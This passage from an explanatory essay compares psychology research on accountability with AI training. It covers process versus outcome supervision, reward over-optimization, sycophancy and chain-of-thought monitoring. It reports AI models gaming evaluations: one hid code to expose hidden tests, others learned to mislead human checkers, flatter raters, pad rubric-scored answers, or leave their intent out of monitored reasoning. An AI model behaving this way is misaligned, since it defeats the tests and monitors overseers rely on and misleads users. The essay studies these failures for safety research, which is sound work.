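In the third experiment, 86 students learned an additive task with four features. The typical error was 1.38 for the process group and 1.71 for the outcome group. This time the researchers also fitted two models to each student's predictions. One added up weighted features, and the other, a memory model, compared each phone with phones the student had already seen. Among students who described themselves as less analytical, process accountability made predictions look more like a weighted sum. It did not change how well the memory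 model fitted.

In these experiments, the data show only that outcome accountability did no worse than process accountability on the complex task, though Patil and colleagues later wrote that it had improved performance.

Another, simpler possible explanation for the lack of a difference is that hardly anyone learned the complex task. A student who ignored the features and always answered with the average popularity, 4.7, would have had a typical error of about 2.3 points, before counting the noise. The students' typical error over the whole session was 2.35. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 3.4, and the students' error was 3.41. Their predictions improved only slightly between the first round and the last. An experiment in which most people do little better than guessing the average can't show whether process accountability would help or harm someone able to learn the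 pattern.

### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock concluded in their 1999 review that accountability leads people to think harder and more self-critically only under certain conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must care about accuracy, care more about process than any particular result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

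*An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) explains why timing and the audience's views matter much as the theory behind *Accountable for What?* does. People who can't guess what the audience thinks criticise their own judgment in advance to avoid looking foolish.

AI training can meet some of these conditions more easily than others:

- **Learning of it beforehand.** Developers can meet this in form by scoring reasoning that the model writes before its answer, instead of asking for a justification afterwards. Whether the model has already settled on an answer by then is a separate question.
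- **Not knowing the audience's views.** This is the hardest to meet, because the scores themselves teach a model what a grader likes. Developers could change graders during training or keep some back for testing, but the model would still learn whatever the graders had in common.
- **An audience that cares about accuracy.** Developers can choose this, and for problems with checkable answers they can test whether a grader's scores track the truth. An essay or a business plan offers no such test.
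- **An audience that cares about process.** Process supervision meets this by definition.
- **A well-informed audience.** This depends on the task. The people who labelled algebra steps for Lightman and colleagues could check every line. The auditor in Byrnes's example of the laser sensor could not tell whether the AI needed to buy the safety standard.
- **A legitimate reason to ask.** This condition is about how people react to being questioned, since they resist supervision that treats them as lazy or incompetent. Training changes a model's weights whether or not the model regards the grader as legitimate, so the condition may not matter.

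AI training is least able to meet the condition that separates careful thought from pleasing the audience. Developers who cite Lerner and Tetlock in support of process supervision would therefore be relying on results from a situation they cannot easily reproduce.

### How reliable are the experiments?

The samples were small. The second experiment by de Langhe and colleagues had about 22 students in each of its four groups, and its key result only just reached statistical significance. Moser and colleagues had about 25 students in each of their three groups. The sessions were also short, at about 45 minutes in the Moser study. The main exception is a forecasting tournament that ran for ten months, and its results were more complicated.

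The tasks are also unusually tidy. De Langhe and colleagues set each phone's popularity with a fixed formula they had written, and during training they told students the right answer after each prediction. An intelligence analyst rarely gets prompt feedback, and the causes of one ceasefire's collapse may not apply to the next.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) looked for the same effects and did not find them. Its participants had to justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials, whereas de Langhe's students expected one interview at the end. This difference may explain the different results, but an effect that disappears when people must justify their judgments more often is a poor guide to AI training, in which a grader may score every attempt.

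Patil and colleagues suggest that the process groups may have done better because expecting an interview about their thinking made students feel that the researchers valued their contribution. Students who expected only a score or a bonus got no such message. Any advantage that came from feeling respected would not carry over to a model. Patil and colleagues cited a meta-analysis of such signals, which combines the results of many studies, but it was still in progress.

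Later reviewers are cautious. Hall and colleagues found 57 empirical articles set in organizations and published since 1998, and describe the results as mixed. Accountability has reduced some biases and made others worse, including age stereotyping. They recommend looking for the conditions that change its effects, and for effects that reverse when there is too much accountability. Sluga tests both kinds of accountability in a doctoral dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, stresses the need for replication, and asks whether the differences between the two kinds are robust or depend on factors researchers do not yet understand.

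Evidence from workplaces is even scarcer. Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies and noted in *Do the Right Thing* that few researchers had tested accountability on working managers. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) reported that nobody had yet tested in a workplace whether accountability reduces discrimination, although it is a common recommendation.

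### What can a designer of AI training borrow?

De Langhe's distinction between tasks is the most useful idea to borrow. Grading a learner's method should help most when the method consists of parts she can state and correct one at a time, as in algebra. It should help less when the meaning of each piece of evidence depends on the rest. For example, troop movements near a border may be routine while peace talks are going well but a warning after the talks fail. The second experiment suggests that a learner who already looks for rules may gain little from such grading. A model that already reasons well step by step might therefore gain less from step scores than a weaker one.

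These are hypotheses about AI, because the cause of the improvement would be different. In the experiments, students looked for a rule because they expected an interview, and nobody graded their method until they had finished the task. A model learns from the step scores themselves. If step scoring helped on algebra and not on forecasting, the pattern would match the students', but the experiments would not explain it.

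The experiments also give no reason to hide results from a learner. The students in de Langhe's process groups saw the correct popularity after each prediction while they were learning, as the outcome groups did. They learned from outcomes while expecting to be judged on their method. A model trained only on step scores gets no such feedback, so these students are more like a model trained on both step scores and outcomes.

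## Does AI training push harder on the measure than accountability pushes on people?

People who are held accountable for a measure often learn to manipulate it. Tetlock and Mellers recount a case at H. J. Heinz, a food company that paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. Managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods to customers and by paying for services before receiving them. Both tricks earned the managers bonuses but hurt the company as a whole.

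AI developers face the same problem, which they call over-optimization: pushing a measured score so hard that it rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Findings about accountable people may be a poor guide to AI training if training pushes on the score much harder than an employer can. Training could do so because it compares many more attempts, because it changes the system itself, or because the system lacks the other motives that restrain an employee.

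### Keeping the best of many attempts

A person held accountable makes few attempts compared with a model in training. The students in De Langhe's study made 120 predictions and expected to justify their method once. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run in which a model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded answers in total. The algorithm compared each answer only with the others to the same question, but each step started from the weights left by the previous one, so small preferences could build up.

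A simpler kind of selection shows what happens to a score as the comparisons multiply. Suppose an intelligence agency collects *n* memos on a ceasefire and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the memo's true quality plus an independent error by the grader. Quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agency repeated the contest many times, the winning memo would on average look like this:

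| Memos compared | Winning score | True quality | Error | Quality if the grader made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages √2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.58. Quality and error vary equally, and the agency sees only their sum, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score.

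Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. True quality accounts for this share of the winning score:

share = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the grader's errors had a standard deviation of 2, the share would fall to one fifth. The best of 1,000 memos would score 7.25 but have a true quality of 1.45.

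As selection grows, the score overstates quality by more, but quality also keeps rising. An agency that compared 1,000 memos, expecting a quality of 4.58 and getting 2.29, would still have done better than if it had compared ten. Independent, well-behaved errors therefore cannot explain why quality sometimes falls.

### When a few errors are enormous

About one in a thousand normally distributed errors is more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a billion is more than 6. A grader with a bug can make much larger errors. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its extreme values are rare, but not nearly as rare as in a normal distribution.

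Suppose the chance that an error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* of at least 1. One memo in a hundred then gets an error above 10, and one in a million gets an error above 1,000. Quality almost always stays between −5 and 5. Among a million memos, the largest error typically exceeds the next largest by hundreds of points, so the memo with that error wins even if its quality is ordinary. The winner's expected quality is about 0.003. With 1,000 memos it is about 0.08, compared with 2.29 when errors were normal. Picking the best of ten still helps, but the gain almost disappears when picking from much larger pools.

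Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of attempts scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all attempts as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, average quality keeps rising, provided quality has no upper limit.

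They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors in them were too. The danger they describe is therefore more a possibility for graders that developers might build than something they found in these two models.

Kwa and colleagues note that capping the score prevents this failure. Pass-or-fail grading has such a cap, but rare exploits can still make up most of the passes when a task is hard. Suppose one attempt in 100 exploits a bug and always passes. Exploits would make up 2 per cent of the passes on a task that honest attempts solve half the time, but 91 per cent on a task that honest attempts solve once in a thousand tries. Outcome supervision would then mostly reinforce cheating on hard tasks, where developers most want progress.

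### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization. Having people rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimized a language model to score well on a smaller reward model and tracked the gold score of its answers.

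They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's answers have moved from those it would have given at the start. For picking the best of *n* answers, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed two curves:

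R_best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

R_RL = d × (α − β × log d)

The second curve is for reinforcement learning. The starting model scores 0, and α and β are constants that depend on the method and the grader. Under best-of-*n* selection, quality at first rises by about α for each unit of *d*, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

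Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the grader scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the grader may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* curve to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger graders and more training data reduced the damage. But the gold standard was a model, and the researchers thought their systems were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

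More recent work covers the role of data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe as neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where *M* is the number of human comparisons used to train the grader and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Whichever is smaller sets the limit, so optimizing far beyond log *M* brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. More data helps slowly. In their theoretical model, doubling the gain that the data allow would take roughly a trillion comparisons instead of a thousand.

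They tested the formula with another large model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, but a plain logarithm of *M* fitted almost as well, so the tests are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

The same rise and fall appears when the grader is a language model using a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weaker grader and had a stronger one mark the same answers every 20 steps. The score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker grader climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the score from the stronger grader fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

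The stronger grader is not ground truth. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would shift its whole score curve without making it turn downwards. They concede that a bias that changed with the model's answers could cause a downturn, but the answers also became more alike and more like templates, which supports their view that the decline is real.

### Choosing an answer and changing the writer

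Best-of-*n* selection, which doesn't change the model, is the closest AI counterpart to an agency that picks the best memo and files the rest. Reinforcement learning does change the model. Gao and colleagues found that under selection, KL divergence from the original model grows with the logarithm of *n*, so going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises it only from 5.9 to 10. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

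Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than selection to reach the same quality, but its gold score peaked higher. Its effects also persist. If Heinz had abolished the bonus, its managers would have had no further reason to move shipments, but a model keeps the habits that earned reward after grading ends and applies them to questions that nobody grades. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary because its rubrics reward good organization.

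Repetition also changes which grading errors matter. In the memo example, a lucky error decides one contest. Over thousands of training steps, random errors largely cancel out because they favour one kind of answer as often as another, but a grader's consistent preference does not. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as optimization pressure building up on the bias while true quality fails to improve.

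Like AI models in training, employees learn what their managers prefer, and accountability can change employees permanently. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between pressure that changes what analysts say they think and pressure that changes how they actually think. An analyst who only flatters her supervisor can stop when he leaves. But a weight update changes whatever produced the rewarded text, and developers cannot choose whether that was a surface habit or something deeper.

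### Motives other than the score

Byrnes's point that an employee always has next week's meeting to think about also applies to gaming a measure. A Heinz manager who moved a shipment had to deal with the customer, might have had to explain himself to an auditor or a colleague, and might have felt ashamed. These concerns did not stop the managers, but they may limit how far people go. As Tetlock and Mellers tell it, the managers moved real shipments and did not invent sales.

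A training score contains nothing like this unless developers add it. They commonly add a penalty on KL divergence, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Since that starting point comes largely from human writing, the penalty could preserve some ordinary human restraint. Gao and colleagues found that it worked only like stopping training early, because it did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting point. In the DeepSeek run, the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's movement without keeping it close to where it began.

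Kwa and colleagues show why the KL penalty can fail against rare, extreme exploits. Suppose a model produces a nonsensical answer that scores 1,000 once in a million attempts. Training it to produce this answer once in a hundred attempts adds 10 to its average score. The resulting KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 1.4 for picking the best of ten answers. The model's score rises sharply even though the other 99 answers in every hundred stay the same.

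Current systems do break rules to raise their scores. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same evaluation software.

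| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven full-time working weeks. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although both are based on the same model and the same attempts. METR considers none of the figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest figure probably reflects cheating more than ability.

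A pass-or-fail score that missed the cheating would have rewarded it. But these results come from a test, and METR did not trace the behaviour to any particular part of the model's training. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

The argument that training differs from management only in degree, because people game measures too, is largely right. The arithmetic of the memos applies unchanged to people. If luck and skill vary equally among 1,000 traders and a bank promotes the one with the best record, half of that trader's lead over the average is due to luck. The Heinz managers found the weak point in their bonus rule without millions of attempts. Gaming may also change an organization permanently, if managers who refuse to do it leave and new ones learn from those who stay.

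But in Gao's curves, the same grader improves quality under light pressure and damages it under heavy pressure. A student who expects one interview is probably near the start of the curve, where accountability can help. Even a careful experiment on such students cannot show where quality peaks. A finding that is true of people can therefore predict the wrong effect for a model that has trained against the same standard for thousands of steps.

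Developers also have an advantage over employers, because they can choose how hard training pushes on the measure. They can stop a training run, return to an earlier version of the model and test it with a grader that wasn't used in training, whereas Heinz could not repeat a year under a different bonus rule.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared training with a weak grader and training with a strong one. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The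 better grader therefore kept reward hacking from growing during these runs but did not remove it.

The weak grader's scores were highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked, so developers could not have detected the decline from the weak grader's scores alone. Developers can keep the pressure at a useful level only if they have a second measure that is not used in training.

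Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a theoretical case for such limits in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed and imperfect objective tends to produce catastrophic outcomes. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. A developer cannot work out the right amount for a particular model from a proof of this kind.

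### Which human findings should weaken or strengthen?

The advantage of judging people on process should weaken. One argument for process accountability is that people can easily corrupt outcome measures, as the Heinz managers did, but process measures can be corrupted too. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts spend their effort persuading superiors that their methods are rigorous. In AI, *VeriGate* reports that when training directly optimized the combined scores from a process reward model, those scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

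The benefit of an audience with unknown views should weaken too, even if developers vary the audience. Yang and colleagues tried something close to this by removing a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model could not rely on any one criterion earning reward. On science questions, this reduced the decline in the stronger grader's score but did not prevent it. The score fell 16.4 points from its peak with about half of the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

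People distort their work to suit a measure, and this effect should be stronger in AI training. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who expected to explain their method used more irrelevant information. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a stronger version in a model trained with rubrics to answer medical questions. Its answers became four times as long, and its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on criteria written by physicians and kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria, but the physicians' criteria tested whether the answer got the decision right for that patient. To the message "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

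Cutting the answers by 42 per cent did not restore the lost quality, so length alone was not the cause. The rubric scored each criterion separately, so a reminder to drink water could add as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needed emergency care, and was much easier to produce. Tetlock and Mellers suggested that managers of intelligence analysts might similarly raise their accuracy scores by taking on more questions that are easy to predict.

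People also tend to adopt positions they know their audience will accept. AI training should strengthen this tendency too when a grader has consistent opinions, because training can fit a model to preferences that the grader has never stated and would not endorse. A supervisor who likes confident memos may get more of them from his staff, but a model trained on his scores could learn exactly how much confidence he rewards, on which subjects and in which phrases, whether or not the evidence supports that confidence.

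## Does having to justify reasoning make it better, or only more acceptable?

A student who expects to explain her judgment can think harder about the question or look for an answer that will be easy to defend. Both approaches often produce the same answer, because good answers tend to have good reasons behind them. Psychologists have designed experiments in which the two approaches produce different answers, and some of these experiments closely resemble the tests researchers now run on language models.

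### Choosing what is easy to defend

Justifiability bias means preferring the option that is easiest to defend to the audience over the one that is best. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) looked for it by asking 372 marketing students to choose between products that differed in two respects. One six-pack of beer cost $1.90 and was rated 65 for quality, and another cost $2.80 and was rated 75. Some students also saw a third beer that cost $3.10 and was rated 75.

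Nobody has a reason to buy the third beer, because the $2.80 one is just as good and cheaper. But the third beer gives buyers a reason to choose the $2.80 one, which is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. Other students saw a different third beer, which gave them the same kind of reason to choose the $1.90 beer. The researcher promised some students confidentiality and told the rest that their classmates would evaluate their choices by name and might ask them for reasons.

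| Share choosing the $2.80 beer | No decoy | Decoy that favours it | Decoy that favours the $1.90 beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices confidential | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| Choices open to evaluation | 73% | 87% | 53% |

Switching the decoy moved the beer's share by 10 points among students whose choices were confidential and by 34 points among students who might have to justify theirs. The shift was about 17 points larger in the second group when averaged across the beers and a similar choice between cars.

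Simonson attributes this to the students not knowing their classmates' preferences. If a student argues that quality matters more than price, a classmate may disagree. If she argues that her beer is as good as another one and costs less, nobody can disagree, whatever their tastes. That argument is sound, but it doesn't help her choose between the two beers that anyone would consider buying.

He also asked 21 graduate students to think aloud. One had rated a supermarket's distance as 10 out of 10 in importance and its variety as 4, and first chose the nearest shop. The student switched to a shop farther away after noticing that it was both closer and better stocked than a third.

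No one can say which beer a student ought to prefer, so these experiments show inconsistency more than error. The decoys also influenced students whose choices were fully confidential. In Simonson's statistical model, a decoy's effect was 1.17 for them and 1.61 for students who might have to justify their choices, so the audience strengthened an existing tendency. His related prediction, that an audience would make people more likely to choose the middle of three options, held in a pilot study but not reliably in the main one. A separate group of students thought middle options were less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify.

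These students expected to defend their choice, not to explain how they made it. Patil and colleagues cite a later study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which people accountable for their process were swayed by decoys and adopted narrower decision strategies. A model that learns from a grader's scores could similarly come to favor arguments that no grader would dispute, whether or not they settle the question.

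### Known and unknown audiences

The students in the beer experiment did not know what their classmates liked. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) varied what participants knew about the views of the person they would answer to. The 325 participants gave their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action, a nuclear weapons freeze and university tuition fees. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Those expecting a conversation were told either nothing about their partner's views, or that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

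In half the conditions, participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale from 1 (conservative) to 7 (liberal). In the other half, they wrote them down afterwards. Coders then rated the thoughts for integrative complexity, also from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the writer sees only one side, 3 means she recognises more than one, and 5 means she also explains how they relate.

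| Expected partner | Opinion, thoughts written first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants who knew their partner's politics shifted their opinions towards the partner's. Those who didn't know held roughly the same opinions as the anonymous group but thought about them in a more complex way, trying to anticipate objections. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience's views should be unknown. The gain was modest, since a complexity score of 2.05 is still below the score for recognising two sides. Greater complexity also may or may not bring accuracy, and questions about capital punishment have no correct answers to check against.

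Opinions shifted reliably only among participants who had written down their thoughts first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity to be a shortcut for people who did not want to think. They concluded that these participants had worked out how the partner saw the issue and adopted some of that view. So thinking longer was part of how people came to agree with their audience. If the same holds for language models, a longer chain of thought may not stop a model from telling people what they want to hear.

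An audience had the opposite effect on participants who wrote down their thoughts after committing to an opinion. Those who expected to justify their opinions wrote simpler thoughts than anonymous participants did. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, which means collecting reasons why one is right and critics are wrong. A developer who asks a model to explain an answer it has already given is asking for the kind of text these participants wrote.

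Tetlock described two forms of conformity in an interview with Government Executive (2017). People sometimes drift unconsciously towards what they take to be the consensus, and sometimes move towards it deliberately, then return to their original position when the audience leaves. He calls the second an elastic-band shift.

### Careful thought about the wrong evidence

Having to justify reasoning to an unknown audience does not guarantee better judgment either. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert. Some read only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80 per cent of a separate group had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades. Participants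 were told to answer 3.0, roughly the university's average, if they had nothing useful to go on.

Half the participants expected a taped interview about how they had formed their impressions. They learned this before seeing any evidence, and they did not know the interviewers' views. Accountability of roughly this kind works best in other experiments, but here it made a known bias worse.

Without the useless details, both groups' predictions were about 0.6 of a grade point from the average. Adding the details reduced that distance by 45 per cent, to 0.32, for unaccountable participants and by 82 per cent, to 0.11, for accountable participants. In a second task, judging whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, the corresponding reductions were 38 and 82 per cent.

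Participants' written thoughts show how this happened. One decided that Robert was cheerful and therefore superficial, and so probably had poor grades, while another took his tennis playing as a sign that he was energetic and had good grades. Simple caution cannot explain the result, because accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others when the additional facts were relevant. They used more of the information they were given but were no better at judging which of it was relevant.

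People usually assume that someone describing a stranger has chosen relevant facts, so some of this may be politeness towards the researchers. But both groups could make that assumption, and the details influenced the accountable group much more.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found a similar tendency. It matters for process rewards because a grader who asks only whether each step is sound will approve "Robert plays tennis" as a true statement. Graders therefore have to mark steps for relevance as well as truth.

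### Models that agree with their raters

Sycophancy in a language model means agreeing with the user or rater whether or not they are right. Tetlock and Mellers use the same word for analysts who shift their views to support a politician's flawed picture of the world. The usual test for sycophancy has the same design as the 1989 experiment. Researchers ask a model the same question several times, vary the opinion that the user expresses, and check whether the answer changes.

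*SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases when the user objected. They went from wrong to right in about 44 per cent of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15 per cent. Counting every change as sycophancy therefore overstates the harm, because an objection can contain a good reason, but a model that yields to good and bad objections alike is not judging their merits.

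Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice, where no answer key exists. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, also from 2025, they reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. People who had discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make peace, but rated the model's answers as better. Training that rewards ratings like these will favour agreement. Newer models may behave differently from those in both studies.

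In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Raters can also be wrong about facts. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and had people check the answers within three to ten minutes. Although nobody had set out to train the models to mislead, they became better at convincing the checkers but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the checkers accepted rose about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 on programming problems.

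The models in that study are old, and a checker with an hour and a computer would have caught more mistakes. But the 2026 study of medical answers trained against a rubric still found a gap between approval and quality.

The person in Tetlock's example of an elastic-band shift returns to her own opinion. A sycophantic model's answers can also shift temporarily, agreeing with a liberal user and then with a conservative one an hour later, but its tendency to agree persists, and it may have no settled opinion to return to.

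### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

These findings all concern the output a model gives people. The chain of thought is a harder case, because developers also read it to find out what a model is doing. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can train it to leave its intent out of that reasoning.

Some developers have responded by not grading the chain of thought. OpenAI set out this policy on 29 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, but should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records and watch for harmful actions during training. The model is therefore penalised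 for what it does, and its reasoning stays available as evidence. OpenAI said these practices covered only reinforcement learning and that it expected them to change.

At the intelligence agency, the equivalent would be a supervisor who grades an analyst's memo without reading her notebook. A security officer may read the notebook for signs of misconduct, but nothing in it affects the analyst's pay. A human analyst would still write the notebook carefully, knowing that someone might read it, whereas a model's weights change only in response to the score.

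OpenAI's policy of not showing graders the chain of thought has a drawback. A grader who sees only the answer gives full reward to the algebra solution that makes a mistake but still ends with 14, so training reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the text. The same applies to reasoning that is muddled, needlessly long or based on a false assumption. Graders cannot score the steps of a chain of thought without seeing it, so a developer who adopts the policy gives up one of the main forms of process supervision.

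If a chain of thought contains a plan to cheat, the developer can stop the run, repair the test environment or penalise the cheating, but does not train against the written plan. Leaving the plan uncorrected makes sense only if being able to see later plans is more valuable than correcting this one.

Developers can recover some of the loss by grading text that they don't rely on for monitoring, such as proposed actions (as in MONA) or a separate explanation that the model writes for readers. The explanation may then turn into defensive bolstering, so developers have to treat it as a presentation of the answer, not a record of how the model reached it. Grading answers also changes the weights that produce the reasoning, so it always puts some pressure on the reasoning.

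### Does the policy keep reasoning informative?

Some evidence comes from an accident at OpenAI, which discovered that graders had seen the chains of thought during part of the training of several released models. In its announcement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI described this exposure as limited and reported no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

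In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood, which discussed its review with OpenAI staff, also said that Anthropic had made the same mistake, exposing chains of thought to graders in 8 per cent of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

This is reassuring about small mistakes, but it is weak evidence about the policy itself. The graders could see the reasoning, but they were not told to reward reasoning that looked good. If the damage comes from heavy, deliberate grading, a limited accident would not reveal it. The accident also cannot show that reasoning no grader has ever seen is informative.

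Other research tests whether models can control their reasoning text when asked. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers at OpenAI and three universities gave more than 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", noted that it had done so and then wrote it four more times. Success rates in the reasoning ranged from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10 per cent. The models followed such instructions in their final answers 38 to 69 per cent of the time.

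OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this limitation as good news for safety. Training on checked answers lowered models' ability to control their reasoning more than tenfold, which supports the policy of grading only the result. Such grading doesn't teach a model to manage how its reasoning looks, and the skill seems to fade or never develop.

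But a model that cannot avoid a word on request, and fails every other one of these tests, could still leave out what determined its answer. Tests of faithfulness are designed to check for that. The control tests also measure how far an instruction can change a model's reasoning, and thousands of training steps might change it more. The researchers also found that larger open-weight models controlled their reasoning better than smaller ones, and that telling a model about the monitoring raised its success rate by up to four percentage points.

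According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that six people from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls would be detectable. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

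### Can a grader's preferences stay hidden?

Participants in the 1989 study who didn't know their partner's views got no feedback that could reveal them. They knew they would meet one stranger, once, after they had finished.

A model receives a score for every graded attempt, and a simple calculation shows how much the scores give away. Suppose a grader adds a small bonus *b* to any answer that agrees with the questioner, without ever mentioning it, and that his other errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. Compare *n* answers that agree with *n* equally good answers that do not. The gap between the two average scores has a standard error of √(2/n), so the bonus stands out by two standard errors when

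n = 8 ÷ b².

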